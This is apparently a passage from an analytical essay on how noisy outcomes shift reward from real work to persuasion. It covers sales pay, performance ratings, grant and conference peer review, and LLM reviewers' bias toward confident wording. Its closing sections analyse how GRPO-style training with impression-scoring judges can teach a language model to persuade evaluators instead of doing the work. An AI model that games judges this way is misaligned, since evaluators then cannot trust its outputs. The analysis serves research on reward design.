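Among firms with risk-averse salespeople, the incentive share of pay was about half as large where sales were volatile, as the theory predicts. Joseph and Kalwani found no significant difference among firms with risk-tolerant salespeople or when they pooled the two groups.

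The result for risk-averse salespeople is weaker than it looks. The survey did not ask about attitudes to risk, so Joseph and Kalwani inferred them from how much pay varied relative to its average, reasoning that people who dislike risk choose jobs with steady pay. But a firm with volatile sales can offer steady pay only if it keeps commission small. For example, if sales typically vary by 10%, a salesperson who gets half their pay from commission will see total pay vary by 5%. If sales vary by 25%, commission must be only a fifth of pay to keep that variation at 5%. Comparing firms with similarly steady pay will therefore tend to show less commission where sales are more volatile, whatever the salespeople think about risk. Joseph and Kalwani's regression has the same problem because it also holds this measure of pay variability constant.

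Their figures also include some pay that may depend on a manager's judgement. About 37% of the firms that replied paid a salary and a bonus without commission, and another 35% used all three. Firms that paid both commission and bonuses tended to use the bonuses for goals other than sales volume, such as winning new customers, sometimes with only an implicit standard for success. A large share of incentive pay therefore does not always mean that a large share of pay depends on outcomes.

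Ghosh and John tried to avoid the measurement problems by running experiments. In each pair of participants, one played a firm and the other played a salesperson selling computer systems to car dealers. The firm offered one of three pay plans. The salesperson could reject it, or accept it and buy a list of possible customers. A good list cost more than a poor one but led to more sales, so buying it stood in for working hard. At the end, each participant spun a prize wheel, and higher earnings gave a better chance of winning. The wheel also let the researchers control attitudes to risk. If each extra unit of earnings raised the chance of winning by less than the one before, the participant had reason to avoid risk.

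The three experiments had 25, 33 and 26 pairs. Most of the participants were working managers, but the 33 pairs were MBA students. When salespeople were risk-averse and the firm could not tell which list they had bought, 87% of the firms' choices matched the theory, compared with the third expected from random choice. The match fell to 21% when salespeople were risk-neutral, where pure commission is the best plan under the theory, and to 6% when only one list was available. With only one list, the firm knew how much effort the salesperson had made and, under the theory, should have paid a flat salary.

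Only the 25-pair experiment varied noise, by giving salespeople either four or eight possible customers. When effort was hidden, all seven firms in the four-customer version chose the plan with the larger commission, and five of the six in the eight-customer version chose the plan with the smaller one. Ghosh and John interpret this as evidence that firms protect risk-averse agents from uncertainty.

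But doubling the number of customers also doubled the extra sales that came from working hard, so a smaller commission could provide the same incentive. Under Ghosh and John's parameters, the plan with the larger commission paid $(18+24x)^2$ pesos for $x$ sales, and the other paid $(18+12x)^2$. Buying the good list instead of the poor one raised expected pay by 4,224 pesos both under the larger commission with four customers and under the smaller commission with eight. The standard deviation of sales on the good list also fell from 35% of the average with four customers to 25% with eight. The firms may simply have noticed that they no longer needed to pay as much per sale.

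In Ghosh and John's experiments, nearly all the participants kept some outcome pay when firms could see effort, even though it has no purpose there in theory. Ghosh and John suggest that pure salaries make sense mainly in long-term relationships, which their experiments did not include. If real firms also keep outcome pay when they can see effort, a salesperson has less to gain from persuasion than the theory implies.

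Other laboratory studies also have conflicting results on noise. In *The Impact of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty and Perceived Agent Effectiveness* (1993), Umanath, Ray and Campbell asked participants to set pay for middle managers in insurance. The results did not support the prediction that people would choose less performance pay when the environment seemed more uncertain. Ghosh and John object that the scenarios never specified how effort turned into results, so nobody could calculate the best contract.

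In a simulated workplace, Corgnet and Hernán-González found in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* that employers raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when the link between effort and output was noisier, as predicted. The commission formula also predicts that lower performance pay will reduce work, but the workers produced substantially more in the noisy condition. This suggests that contracts alone are not a reliable guide to how people spend their effort.

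### When uncertainty calls for more outcome pay

Prendergast argues that uncertainty can make firms rely more on results, and his survey of earlier research found many cases where it seems to do so. All three studies he lists on sharecroppers, who pay their rent as a share of the crop, found that those in riskier conditions kept a larger share. Franchising gives the person running an outlet a larger stake in its profits, and three of five studies found that firms were more likely to franchise in riskier businesses. The other two found no clear relationship. Of eleven studies on company executives, three found less incentive pay where risk was higher, three found more and five found no significant difference.

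His explanation is that firms give employees more freedom when they don't know what the employees should be doing. He gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, checks that the local manager carries them out and pays the manager mainly a salary. It knows much less about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profits, because it has no other good way to tell whether the decisions were sensible.

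The same reasoning works for a salesperson who can pursue either of two groups of customers. Suppose the profit from each group is uncertain, with the same average and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The salesperson knows which group is better this year, but the sales manager does not. If the profits follow independent bell curves, the better group earns on average

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\sigma$$

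more than a group that the manager picks blindly. A salesperson on a salary might visit whichever customers are more pleasant, while one on commission has a reason to visit the more profitable ones. If outcome pay costs the firm 1 more than monitoring effort does, and the salesperson's personal preference between the groups is slight, commission becomes worthwhile once $\sigma$ exceeds about 1.8. More uncertainty about which customers to pursue therefore favours more outcome pay.

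This uncertainty differs from outcome noise because Prendergast's employee knows which option is best before choosing it, whereas outcome noise remains after the work is done. Both effects can operate at once. In a firm whose customers differ greatly but order predictably, salespeople need freedom to choose among them and run little risk on commission. If another firm's customers are all alike but a recession could halve their orders, that freedom is worth little and commission makes pay depend heavily on luck. A survey that measures only how much sales fluctuate could put both firms in the same category and find no relationship between noise and pay.

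Prendergast's prediction can reverse if results are easier to distort in uncertain settings. He considers a surgeon whose reward depends on patients' death rates and who can improve the figures by avoiding risky cases. Colleagues would probably notice this in routine appendectomies, but experimental surgery has fewer standard guidelines for comparison. Outcome pay is then less useful where the hospital knows least about what the surgeon should do. He therefore expects uncertainty to increase outcome pay mainly in jobs with good measures of output.

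Sales seems to be such a job, since distorting revenue is usually harder than checking a surgeon's choice of patients. But the sales surveys do not show that commission rises with uncertainty. Prendergast classifies both salesforce studies in his review, by John and Weitz and by Coughlan and Narasimhan, as finding no significant relationship. He does not include the supportive study by Lal and colleagues.

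The sales data slightly favour the standard prediction, because the survey with the best measure of outcome noise supports it. The evidence is weak, though. The larger firm-level surveys found no clear effect, and the favourable results from Joseph and Kalwani and from Ghosh and John have explanations that don't involve noise. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a firm pays less commission just because its revenue is unpredictable.

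Even a firm that cuts commission may not replace it with a manager's judgement. It could pay everyone the same salary, or promote by seniority. To show that noise encourages persuasion, a study would have to find that managers' opinions matter more to salespeople's rewards when revenue is noisier. Studies of the split between salary and commission don't measure this.

### What moves managers' ratings

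Research on performance ratings deals more directly with managers' opinions. Much of it concerns organisational citizenship behaviour, the helpful things employees do beyond their formal duties. A salesperson might help a new colleague prepare for a difficult customer, attend optional meetings or put up with minor inconveniences without complaining. Podsakoff and MacKenzie (1994), in *Organizational Citizenship Behaviors and Sales Unit Effectiveness*, note that such behaviour influences managers' evaluations, perhaps because managers believe it helps the organisation succeed.

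In *The Impact of Organizational Citizenship Behavior on Evaluations of Salesperson Performance*, MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Fetter (1993) examined how citizenship behaviour influences the ratings salespeople receive. Such results are hard to interpret. In a hypothetical salesforce, for example, sales productivity alone might explain 9% of the variance in managers' ratings, while productivity and citizenship behaviour together explain 41%.

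Noise in revenue could produce the 9% figure even if these managers judged perfectly. Suppose a manager knew every salesperson's true quality and rated them on that alone. Revenue would then explain a share of the variance in ratings equal to its reliability, which is the share of the variance in revenue that reflects quality. If that share were 9% and the rest were luck, revenue would explain 9% of the variance in ratings. A manager who had reliable sales figures but mostly ignored them could produce the same result. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how reliable the sales figures were, for instance by checking how well one year's sales predicted the next year's for people in similar territories.

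The additional 32 percentage points also cannot be treated as the effect of persuasion, because citizenship behaviour is often useful work. Helping a new colleague may bring in revenue that appears in the colleague's figures, and a manager who rewards the helper is then correcting a gap in the sales data. The same behaviour can also win favour, as when a salesperson volunteers only for projects the manager will notice. Figures like these would therefore show how much room there is for persuasion but not how much of it takes place.

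To measure the amount, researchers would need to know how much of the behaviour helps the firm. *Linking Performance Outcomes to Salesperson Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (2012), a study of 207 industrial salespeople, noted that little research had examined the effect of citizenship behaviour on performance outcomes. Also, if the same manager rates both a salesperson's citizenship and their overall performance, a manager who likes the salesperson may score both highly, which makes citizenship look like a stronger influence on the rating than it is. This would still suggest that being liked raises ratings, though the salesperson might have done nothing helpful to earn it.

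In 1999, MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Paine asked whether citizenship behaviour counts for more in evaluations of sales managers than in those of salespeople. A sales manager's results depend heavily on the team, so if it does count for more, that would fit the idea that evaluators rely less on results when results are a poor guide to one person's work. But helping and coordinating other people is also a larger part of a manager's job, so an evaluator could reasonably give it more weight even if luck played no part in sales.

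Comparing salespeople who do the same job would separate these explanations better. Some close a few large orders a year, while others close many small ones. If the reliability of a single order is 0.1 and luck is independent across orders, the reliability of a year's total is about 0.36 for someone with five orders and 0.92 for someone with a hundred. If noise leads managers to rely on impressions, citizenship behaviour should affect the ratings of the person with five orders more. The firm could then check whether salespeople with few orders also spend more time on activities that their manager sees and their customers do not.

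## Grants and peer review when the value of research is hard to predict

Grant panels have to choose projects before there are any results, and reviewers of a finished paper usually decide years before anyone knows whether the work mattered. The value of a project also depends heavily on chance, so reviewers judge mainly by the text and, if they know who wrote it, by the author's record.

In the model with two signals, this is close to the extreme case in which the outcome gives the evaluator no information. The relative return to persuasion then approaches its limit of $g/d$, where $g$ is the effect of a unit of persuasion on the evaluator's impression and $d$ is the effect of a unit of real work. If reviewers can recognise careful thinking in the text, $d$ is high and an author gains little by neglecting research to work on persuasion, but $d$ is low if they mostly respond to confident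 writing.

Research also has a lot of evaluation noise, because reviewers disagree about the same paper or proposal. Outcome noise favours persuasion, whereas noise in how reviewers react to presentation makes persuasion less rewarding. Random variation in the final score makes research and persuasion equally less rewarding. A field in which good work is hard to recognise may well have all three kinds of noise, so the size of each matters.

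### Two committees, one set of papers

The best measurements of reviewer disagreement come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. As chairs of the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence sent a random tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know about the experiment.

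| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of this disagreement was mild. If a borderline verdict counts as agreeing with the verdict next to it, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. But 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews were counted as agreements, and without them the 23% rises to 26.6%. Agreement was especially poor about the best papers. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight at the conference, and only three were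 on both lists.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to estimate the same kind of disagreement at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew about 24-fold. On the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method gave 21.9%, but the actual figure was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably a little low.

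Better agreement would not prove that reviewers were recognising good research. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. An author's incentives depend on what reviewers agree about. If all reviewers like confident prose, the committees agree more, and authors have more reason to write confidently than they would if some reviewers liked it and others found it irritating.

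The 2021 experiment also gave some evidence of how authors ration their effort. They could reply to both committees' first reviews, and the organisers asked them to treat the two sets independently. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score, and some told the organisers that they would write a detailed response only for that copy. Only two of the 50 papers were accepted. The replies may have been honest explanation, persuasion or a mixture, but these authors replied where they thought acceptance was most likely.

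### How well review scores predict citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores with the logarithm of their citations, a rough measure of influence. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

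Reviewer disagreement only partly explains why scores correlate so weakly with citations. If citations depended entirely on the qualities that the two committees agreed about, scores would correlate with them at $\sqrt{0.55}$, or 0.74, across all submissions. The correlation would be lower among accepted papers alone or rejected papers alone, because scores vary less within each group than overall. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, the correlation would be about 0.5 for accepted papers and 0.6 for rejected ones, both far above the actual figures.

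Outcome noise probably accounts for much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. Reviewers scored papers for quality, including technical soundness, and a sound paper on an unfashionable topic may attract few readers. They also rated likely impact separately, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers and that these papers also get more citations. If so, time spent on clear writing is at least partly real work, because it makes the research more useful to other people.

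### Comparing fields

If unpredictability encourages persuasion, there should be more persuasion in fields where good work is harder to recognise. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, tried to identify these fields by analysing about 40,000 grades that reviewers gave to applications at the Research Council of Norway. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy and least in cultural studies and history. However, Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, cites evidence that physicists and sociologists agree about equally when they evaluate colleagues and proposals. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, say that earlier tests of whether consensus falls from the physical to the social sciences gave contradictory and inconclusive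 results.

Pfeffer, Salancik and Leblebici (1976), in *The effect of uncertainty on the use of social influence*, found that universities with members on the US National Science Foundation's advisory panels tended to receive more grant money from the agency. This link was stronger in fields with less agreement about theories and methods. The result fits the idea that evaluators rely more on personal connections when they can't agree on what good work looks like.

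This pattern has other explanations, though. Agencies tend to recruit panel members from strong departments, which would win many grants anyway. Researchers can try to adjust for a department's quality, but measures of quality are less reliable in fields where experts disagree about it, so more of the unmeasured difference between departments will look like influence. Panel members may also sincerely prefer the kind of research that their own department does, and a divided field leaves more room for such preferences. In that case the applicant benefits without having persuaded anyone. Panel membership also measures only access to evaluators, so it doesn't show how much effort applicants put into persuading them.

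Fanelli compared how often researchers in different fields reported support for their hypotheses. He collected 2,434 papers whose authors wrote that they were testing a hypothesis, and found that 84% reported full or partial support. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. After he adjusted for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, as in space science. Fanelli had predicted this pattern because researchers in "softer" fields have more freedom in how they collect, analyse and interpret data.

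Noisy data alone should lower the share of positive results, since they make real effects harder to detect. Suppose every hypothesis in a field is true, but each study has only a 50% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers reported everything honestly, half of the results would be positive. For 91.5% of published results to be positive, either about ten out of every eleven negative results would have to stay unpublished, or researchers would have to analyse the data in ways that made negative results look positive. Leaving out failed tests to impress reviewers is a form of manipulation.

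Fanelli's data cannot show how much of this happens, or why. Psychologists may pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true because they have spent their lives observing people. Volunteers may sense what the researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly. Researchers can also fool themselves without thinking about their evaluators, and fields may differ in how they use the phrase "test the hypothesis".

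The pattern is also fairly weak. Physics and chemistry had higher shares of positive results than general social science, and applied fields had uniformly high shares, whether hard or soft. A paper's discipline and whether it tested several hypotheses together accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Fanelli classified the papers himself and knew which field each came from, although an untrained assistant reached the same verdict on 18 of 20.

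Changes over time are another reason for caution. According to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, a later study by Fanelli found that the share of positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. The subjects can hardly have become that much less predictable in 17 years, so something else must have raised the share, perhaps stronger competition to publish. Whatever raised it could also differ between fields.

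### Does promotional language win grants?

Researchers who study "hype" in science measure persuasion more directly, by tracking how often applicants use words such as "groundbreaking", "unique" and "transformative". Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1985 to 2020. Of the 139 promotional adjectives they tracked, 130 became more common.

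The size of the increase depends on the measure. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* gives an average rise of 1,378% per adjective, but adjectives that were almost unused at first can easily inflate that average. The total frequency of promotional words roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words.

A trend among successful applications can't show whether the words helped, because unsuccessful applicants may have adopted them just as quickly. Applicants may also have been copying their funder. In a second paper from 2022, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, the same researchers found that 138 of the 139 adjectives became more common in the NIH's announcements inviting applications.

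*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the full text of both successful and unsuccessful grant applications. Its main dataset covers 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, which accepted 16.8% of them. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for factors including the applicant's age, gender, publications and earlier grants. The estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the least promotional language to 21% for those with the most. A smaller set of applications to the NIH and the National Science Foundation, all from one university, showed a similar pattern.

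The typical proposal in the Danish data used one promotional word in every hundred and had an estimated 14.8% chance of success. Doubling the number of promotional words would add about 29 to a text of average length. If the association were entirely causal, this would raise the chance of success to about 20%, which is worth roughly $32,000 in expected funding on an average award of $600,000. Changing 29 words takes perhaps an hour. It is hard to believe that so many experienced applicants would pass up such an easy gain, so the causal effect is probably a good deal smaller than the association. The foundation's budget is also limited, so if all applicants added the words, their gains would mostly cancel out.

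Promotional proposals may have been funded more often because their projects were better. Peng and colleagues found more promotional language in proposals that cited unusual combinations of earlier research, their measure of novelty. But novelty in this sense had no significant association with funding, so it can't explain why promotional proposals did better, though other kinds of quality might. Funded projects with more promotional proposals later produced papers in journals with higher impact factors, meaning more citations per article on average. Those projects may have been better, or their leaders may have been good at impressing journal reviewers too.

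Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, and a language model scored the edited text as less positive in tone. No grant reviewers took part, so the test shows little more than that promotional words sound positive. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that gender, age and grant size explained most of the variation in which applicants used such words. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell note that evidence of a causal effect on funding is still lacking.

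A Dutch experiment suggests that the effect may be small in at least some competitions. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* reports that the Dutch Research Council gave a random half of its panellists the full proposals of early-career researchers competing for €800,000 awards, and gave the other half only a one-paragraph summary. All of them also saw the applicants' CVs. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on the rankings. If panellists barely use the full text, its adjectives can't matter much, although the summary could still have contained some of them.

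Relying on CVs should make persuasion less worthwhile, because a CV pools the results of many projects. But other reviewers decided many of those results, such as which papers were published and which grants were funded. A young researcher with two NeurIPS papers may have been lucky with reviewers twice, and Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging people by such counts. If reviewers share a taste for confident writing, the CV also reflects how persuasive the researcher's earlier papers and proposals were.

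### Who applies when evaluation is noisy

Evaluation noise also affects who decides to compete in the first place. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, researchers know the merit $\theta$ of their own projects, and the funder sees it only through a noisy signal, for instance

$$x = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The funder gives grants to everyone whose signal reaches a standard $\hat{x}$, which it sets so as to spend its budget exactly. Applying costs $c$ and a grant is worth $v$ to the researcher, who applies if

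$$v \cdot \Pr(x \ge \hat{x} \mid \theta) \ge c.$$

More noise makes the chance of winning a grant depend less on merit. Weaker researchers have more hope of winning, strong ones lose some of their advantage, and the number of applications rises.

Suppose 100 researchers are competing for 20 grants, and preparing an application takes work worth a fifth of a grant. If the funder evaluates merit perfectly, only the best 20 apply, and all of them win. If it effectively picks at random, all 100 can apply and each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is enough to justify the effort. The funder then receives five times as many applications and funds projects of only average merit.

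Many funders let a field's budget grow with its applications, so that a roughly constant share of applicants succeed. If that share is a fifth, evaluation is perfect, and all applicants know their rank, the bottom four-fifths will not apply. The funder will then support only a fifth of those who remain, so most of them will drop out too, and so on until nobody applies. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. They also show that under such rules a field may gain by making its evaluations noisier, because noise attracts applications, which increase the field's budget.

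Adda and Ottaviani tested their model on a change at the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. Until 2014, the council fixed separate budgets for the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. After that, it divided its budget among fields in proportion to applications. Funding for the social sciences and humanities, where the Norwegian reviewers had disagreed most, rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a field's evaluation noise raised both its applications and its share of the budget by about 0.4 standard deviations.

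This estimate depends on less independent evidence than would be expected from the number of fields. The main equation uses a field's noise relative to that of the fields it competes with for money. The reform changed this relative noise by the same amount for every field in the same broad group, so the estimate comes largely from how three groups diverged. Anything else that made the new rules attractive to social scientists, such as a better success rate than under their old fixed budget, could be mistaken for an effect of noise.

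Researchers in this model can't polish their applications, so it doesn't directly predict how much effort they put into persuasion. It does show how noise could increase the total time spent persuading evaluators, even while reducing what each applicant gains from polishing. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey in which astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours preparing an application. At that rate, going from 20 applications to 100 would raise the total from 2,320 hours to 11,600, though some of this time goes into planning that improves the research. Si and Zhou find that noise can deter unqualified applicants, but in the situation they study, applicants can nearly guarantee a good result by working on the signal itself.

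### LLM reviewers

Large language models now take part in many of these decisions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an official trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after receiving feedback from an LLM. It also cites an audit of LLM reviewers that found a consistent bias towards authors from highly ranked institutions.

Confident wording also sways LLM reviewers. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM reviews of confident and hesitant versions of the same 504 papers. All six LLMs gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hesitant one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the strongest preference, would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant version. It made little difference whether the English resembled that of native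 or non-native speakers.

Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six LLMs gave the hesitant versions lower scores than the original papers, but only two gave the confident versions significantly higher scores than the originals. An author who writes in the usual style would therefore gain little from sounding more confident, but one who carefully qualifies every claim could lose a lot. The penalty is partly reasonable, since authors often hedge because their evidence is weak. But it also gives authors a reason to hide their doubts, which are among the things a reviewer most needs to know.

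Persuasion works best when reviewers respond to presentation and miss flaws in the work. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dycke and Gurevych in which LLM reviewers did not reliably identify faulty scientific reasoning. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) concludes that LLM ratings are not interchangeable with human judgements, partly because LLMs could not distinguish the papers that conferences chose for talks from those they accepted only as posters. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on just three highlighted papers, so this last failure is weaker evidence against LLMs than it would be if people agreed on such choices. On overall scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers slightly better than they matched one another, but a reviewer can agree well with people on average and still be strongly biased towards confident wording.

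LLM reviewers may also be easier to persuade because they are more consistent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Confident wording raised its average score by 0.4 points compared with hesitant wording, which is almost as large as that standard deviation. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, the part of a reviewer's score that other reviewers didn't share had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so an effect of the same size would be much harder to notice. The comparison is rough, because LLMs tend to use a narrower part of the scale. An author can also test drafts on the same model before submitting, which is a slow version of training a model against an LLM judge. If several reviewers of a paper rely on the same model, they will probably share its biases, so adding reviewers won't average the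 biases out.

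## Why a learner may abandon work whose rewards are noisy

In the models so far, agents know the rewards for work and persuasion, but many real agents have to learn them by trying both. Such an agent can settle on persuasion even when honest work has the higher average reward, because early bad luck may lead it to abandon work before it has a good estimate of that average.

### The hot stove effect

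Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while persuasion always earns 0.55. A learner starts with work, keeps a running average of its rewards, and switches permanently to persuasion once that average falls below 0.55.

The first attempt fails 40% of the time, so the learner continues after it with probability 0.60. A failure on the second attempt would bring the average down to 0.5, so only learners with two successes continue, and the probability of still working falls to 0.36. These learners will continue after one failure in the next two attempts, but not after two, so the probability after four attempts is 0.36 × (1 − 0.4²), or about 0.30. Learners with a long run of successes become less likely to quit, but only about 13% of all learners never do, and the other 87% end up with the option that has the lower expected reward.

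Noise causes all of these departures. If work gave a reward of either 0.56 or 0.64 with equal probability, its average reward would still be 0.60, but no learner would ever leave.

A learner that overrates an option discovers the mistake because it keeps choosing that option, but it stops choosing an option it underrates, so that mistake lasts. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that it biases learning against risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk.

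A learner can come to underestimate an option without abandoning it, just by trying it less after bad early results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considered a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if those results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. The option's true average is 0, but the learner's final estimate averages −0.14 when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and −0.71 when it is 5. Bad first results carry more weight because fewer later results dilute them. Learners who correctly allow for sample size are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option.

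The hot stove effect works against whichever option has the noisier rewards, and that option may be persuasion. A salesperson whose first compliment annoys the manager may never try another. The effect favours persuasion only where persuading the evaluator brings more reliable rewards than doing the work.

### How exploration repairs the error

A learner can avoid the trap by continuing to try work now and then. If it does so in one round out of ten, its average for work will eventually approach 0.60 and it will switch back. This may take a long time, because it needs about 380 attempts at work, or nearly 4,000 rounds, before the gap between 0.60 and 0.55 is twice the standard error of its estimate. The number of attempts grows with the variance of the rewards and with the inverse square of the gap.

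Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the highest average reward so far and explores at random less and less often. They proved that when a guaranteed reward and a risky one have the same average, the algorithm's probability of choosing the guaranteed one approaches 1. When the risky option had a higher average, the algorithm eventually learned this, but in simulations it first favoured the guaranteed option for a long time.

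One of their remedies is to add a bonus for options the learner has rarely tried. The learner compares

$$\text{average reward} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far, $N$ is how often it has chosen that option, and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. In the worked example with $\rho = 2$, a learner whose first attempt at work fails will try persuasion twice and then return to work. Another remedy gives extra weight to results from options the learner was unlikely to choose.

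Learning more slowly also helps. A learner that attempts work 100 times before choosing permanently would wrongly reject it only about 13% of the time. But Denrell and March point out that slower learning also makes learners persist with bad options. If the true average reward for work were 0.30, the learner would earn 25 fewer units of reward over those 100 attempts than if it had persuaded from the start.

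### Learning from groups of attempts

Developers often use a kind of trial and error called policy-gradient training to adjust a language model towards answers that score well. The model writes several answers to a question, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In a popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the strength of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage,

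$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of rewards in its group.

Unlike the learner in the worked example, which could drop work after one failure, this model changes only slightly with each update, and on average the updates favour whatever earns more. But it still learns only from answers it writes, so a model that never gives good answers can't start learning to. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for how fast GRPO shifts a model towards good answers. If the scorer misjudges 20% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a model that gives good answers 1% of the time improves about 500 times more slowly than one that gives them half the time.

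Noise and difficulty slow this kind of training in different ways. The table covers the three tasks from the opening example, for a model that makes an effort on a random half of its attempts and none on the rest. The last column shows how many attempts of each kind are needed for the difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error.

| Task | Groups of eight with identical results | When one of two attempts succeeds, chance it is the one with work | Attempts of each kind needed |
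|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1% | 97% | 2 |
| Noisy | 1% | 60% | 198 |
| Difficult | 61% | 84% | 69 |

In the noisy task, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, but training often reinforces attempts that succeeded by luck. Persuasion is easier to learn there because it raises the chance of reward from 45% to 61.5%, a difference that shows up after about 71 attempts of each kind instead of 198.

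In the difficult task, most groups fail completely. Every attempt in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight fails completely with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, saw a small coding model's success rate fall to this level during training and never return to its earlier level. They calculate that at least half of all groups of eight are uninformative once the success rate is below 8.3%. For groups of 32, the threshold is 2.1%.

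Groups in which every attempt fails may not explain the whole failure. Aphale and Liu changed the model's earlier training so that it started with a 60% success rate. Few groups should have tied at first, yet the model had the worst peak result of any run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt fails, but this could be because better models fail completely on fewer problems.

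A judge that grades how good an answer looks gives a signal even when every attempt fails. Some developers use graded scores for this reason. In *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, scores for individual steps become the main source of learning when every attempt in a group has the same final outcome. These scores can teach real work if they measure progress, but they teach persuasion if they measure how convincing the answer sounds.

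GRPO can make this problem worse because it divides by the spread of each group's rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for success plus up to 0.05 for a good impression. If every attempt in a group fails, only the impression scores differ, and dividing by their small spread makes them count as much as success does in other groups. With a 2% success rate, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of eight. Developers can limit the effect by leaving out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does.

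Another response is to give rare successes more weight. Budianu and Bejar tested a method that does this on arithmetic puzzles in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*. When only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets 15 times the weight of each failure. If the verifier misjudges a tenth of answers, though, a model with a 2% success rate will have about five false successes for every real one. Reversing 10% of the rewards cut their model's accuracy from 51% to 30%, although they ran each version only once.

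### The case that noise only slows learning

Many machine learning researchers would expect random errors to do little lasting harm, because they cancel out over enough examples. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when most of the labels are randomly wrong, as long as the correct label is the most common one for each digit.

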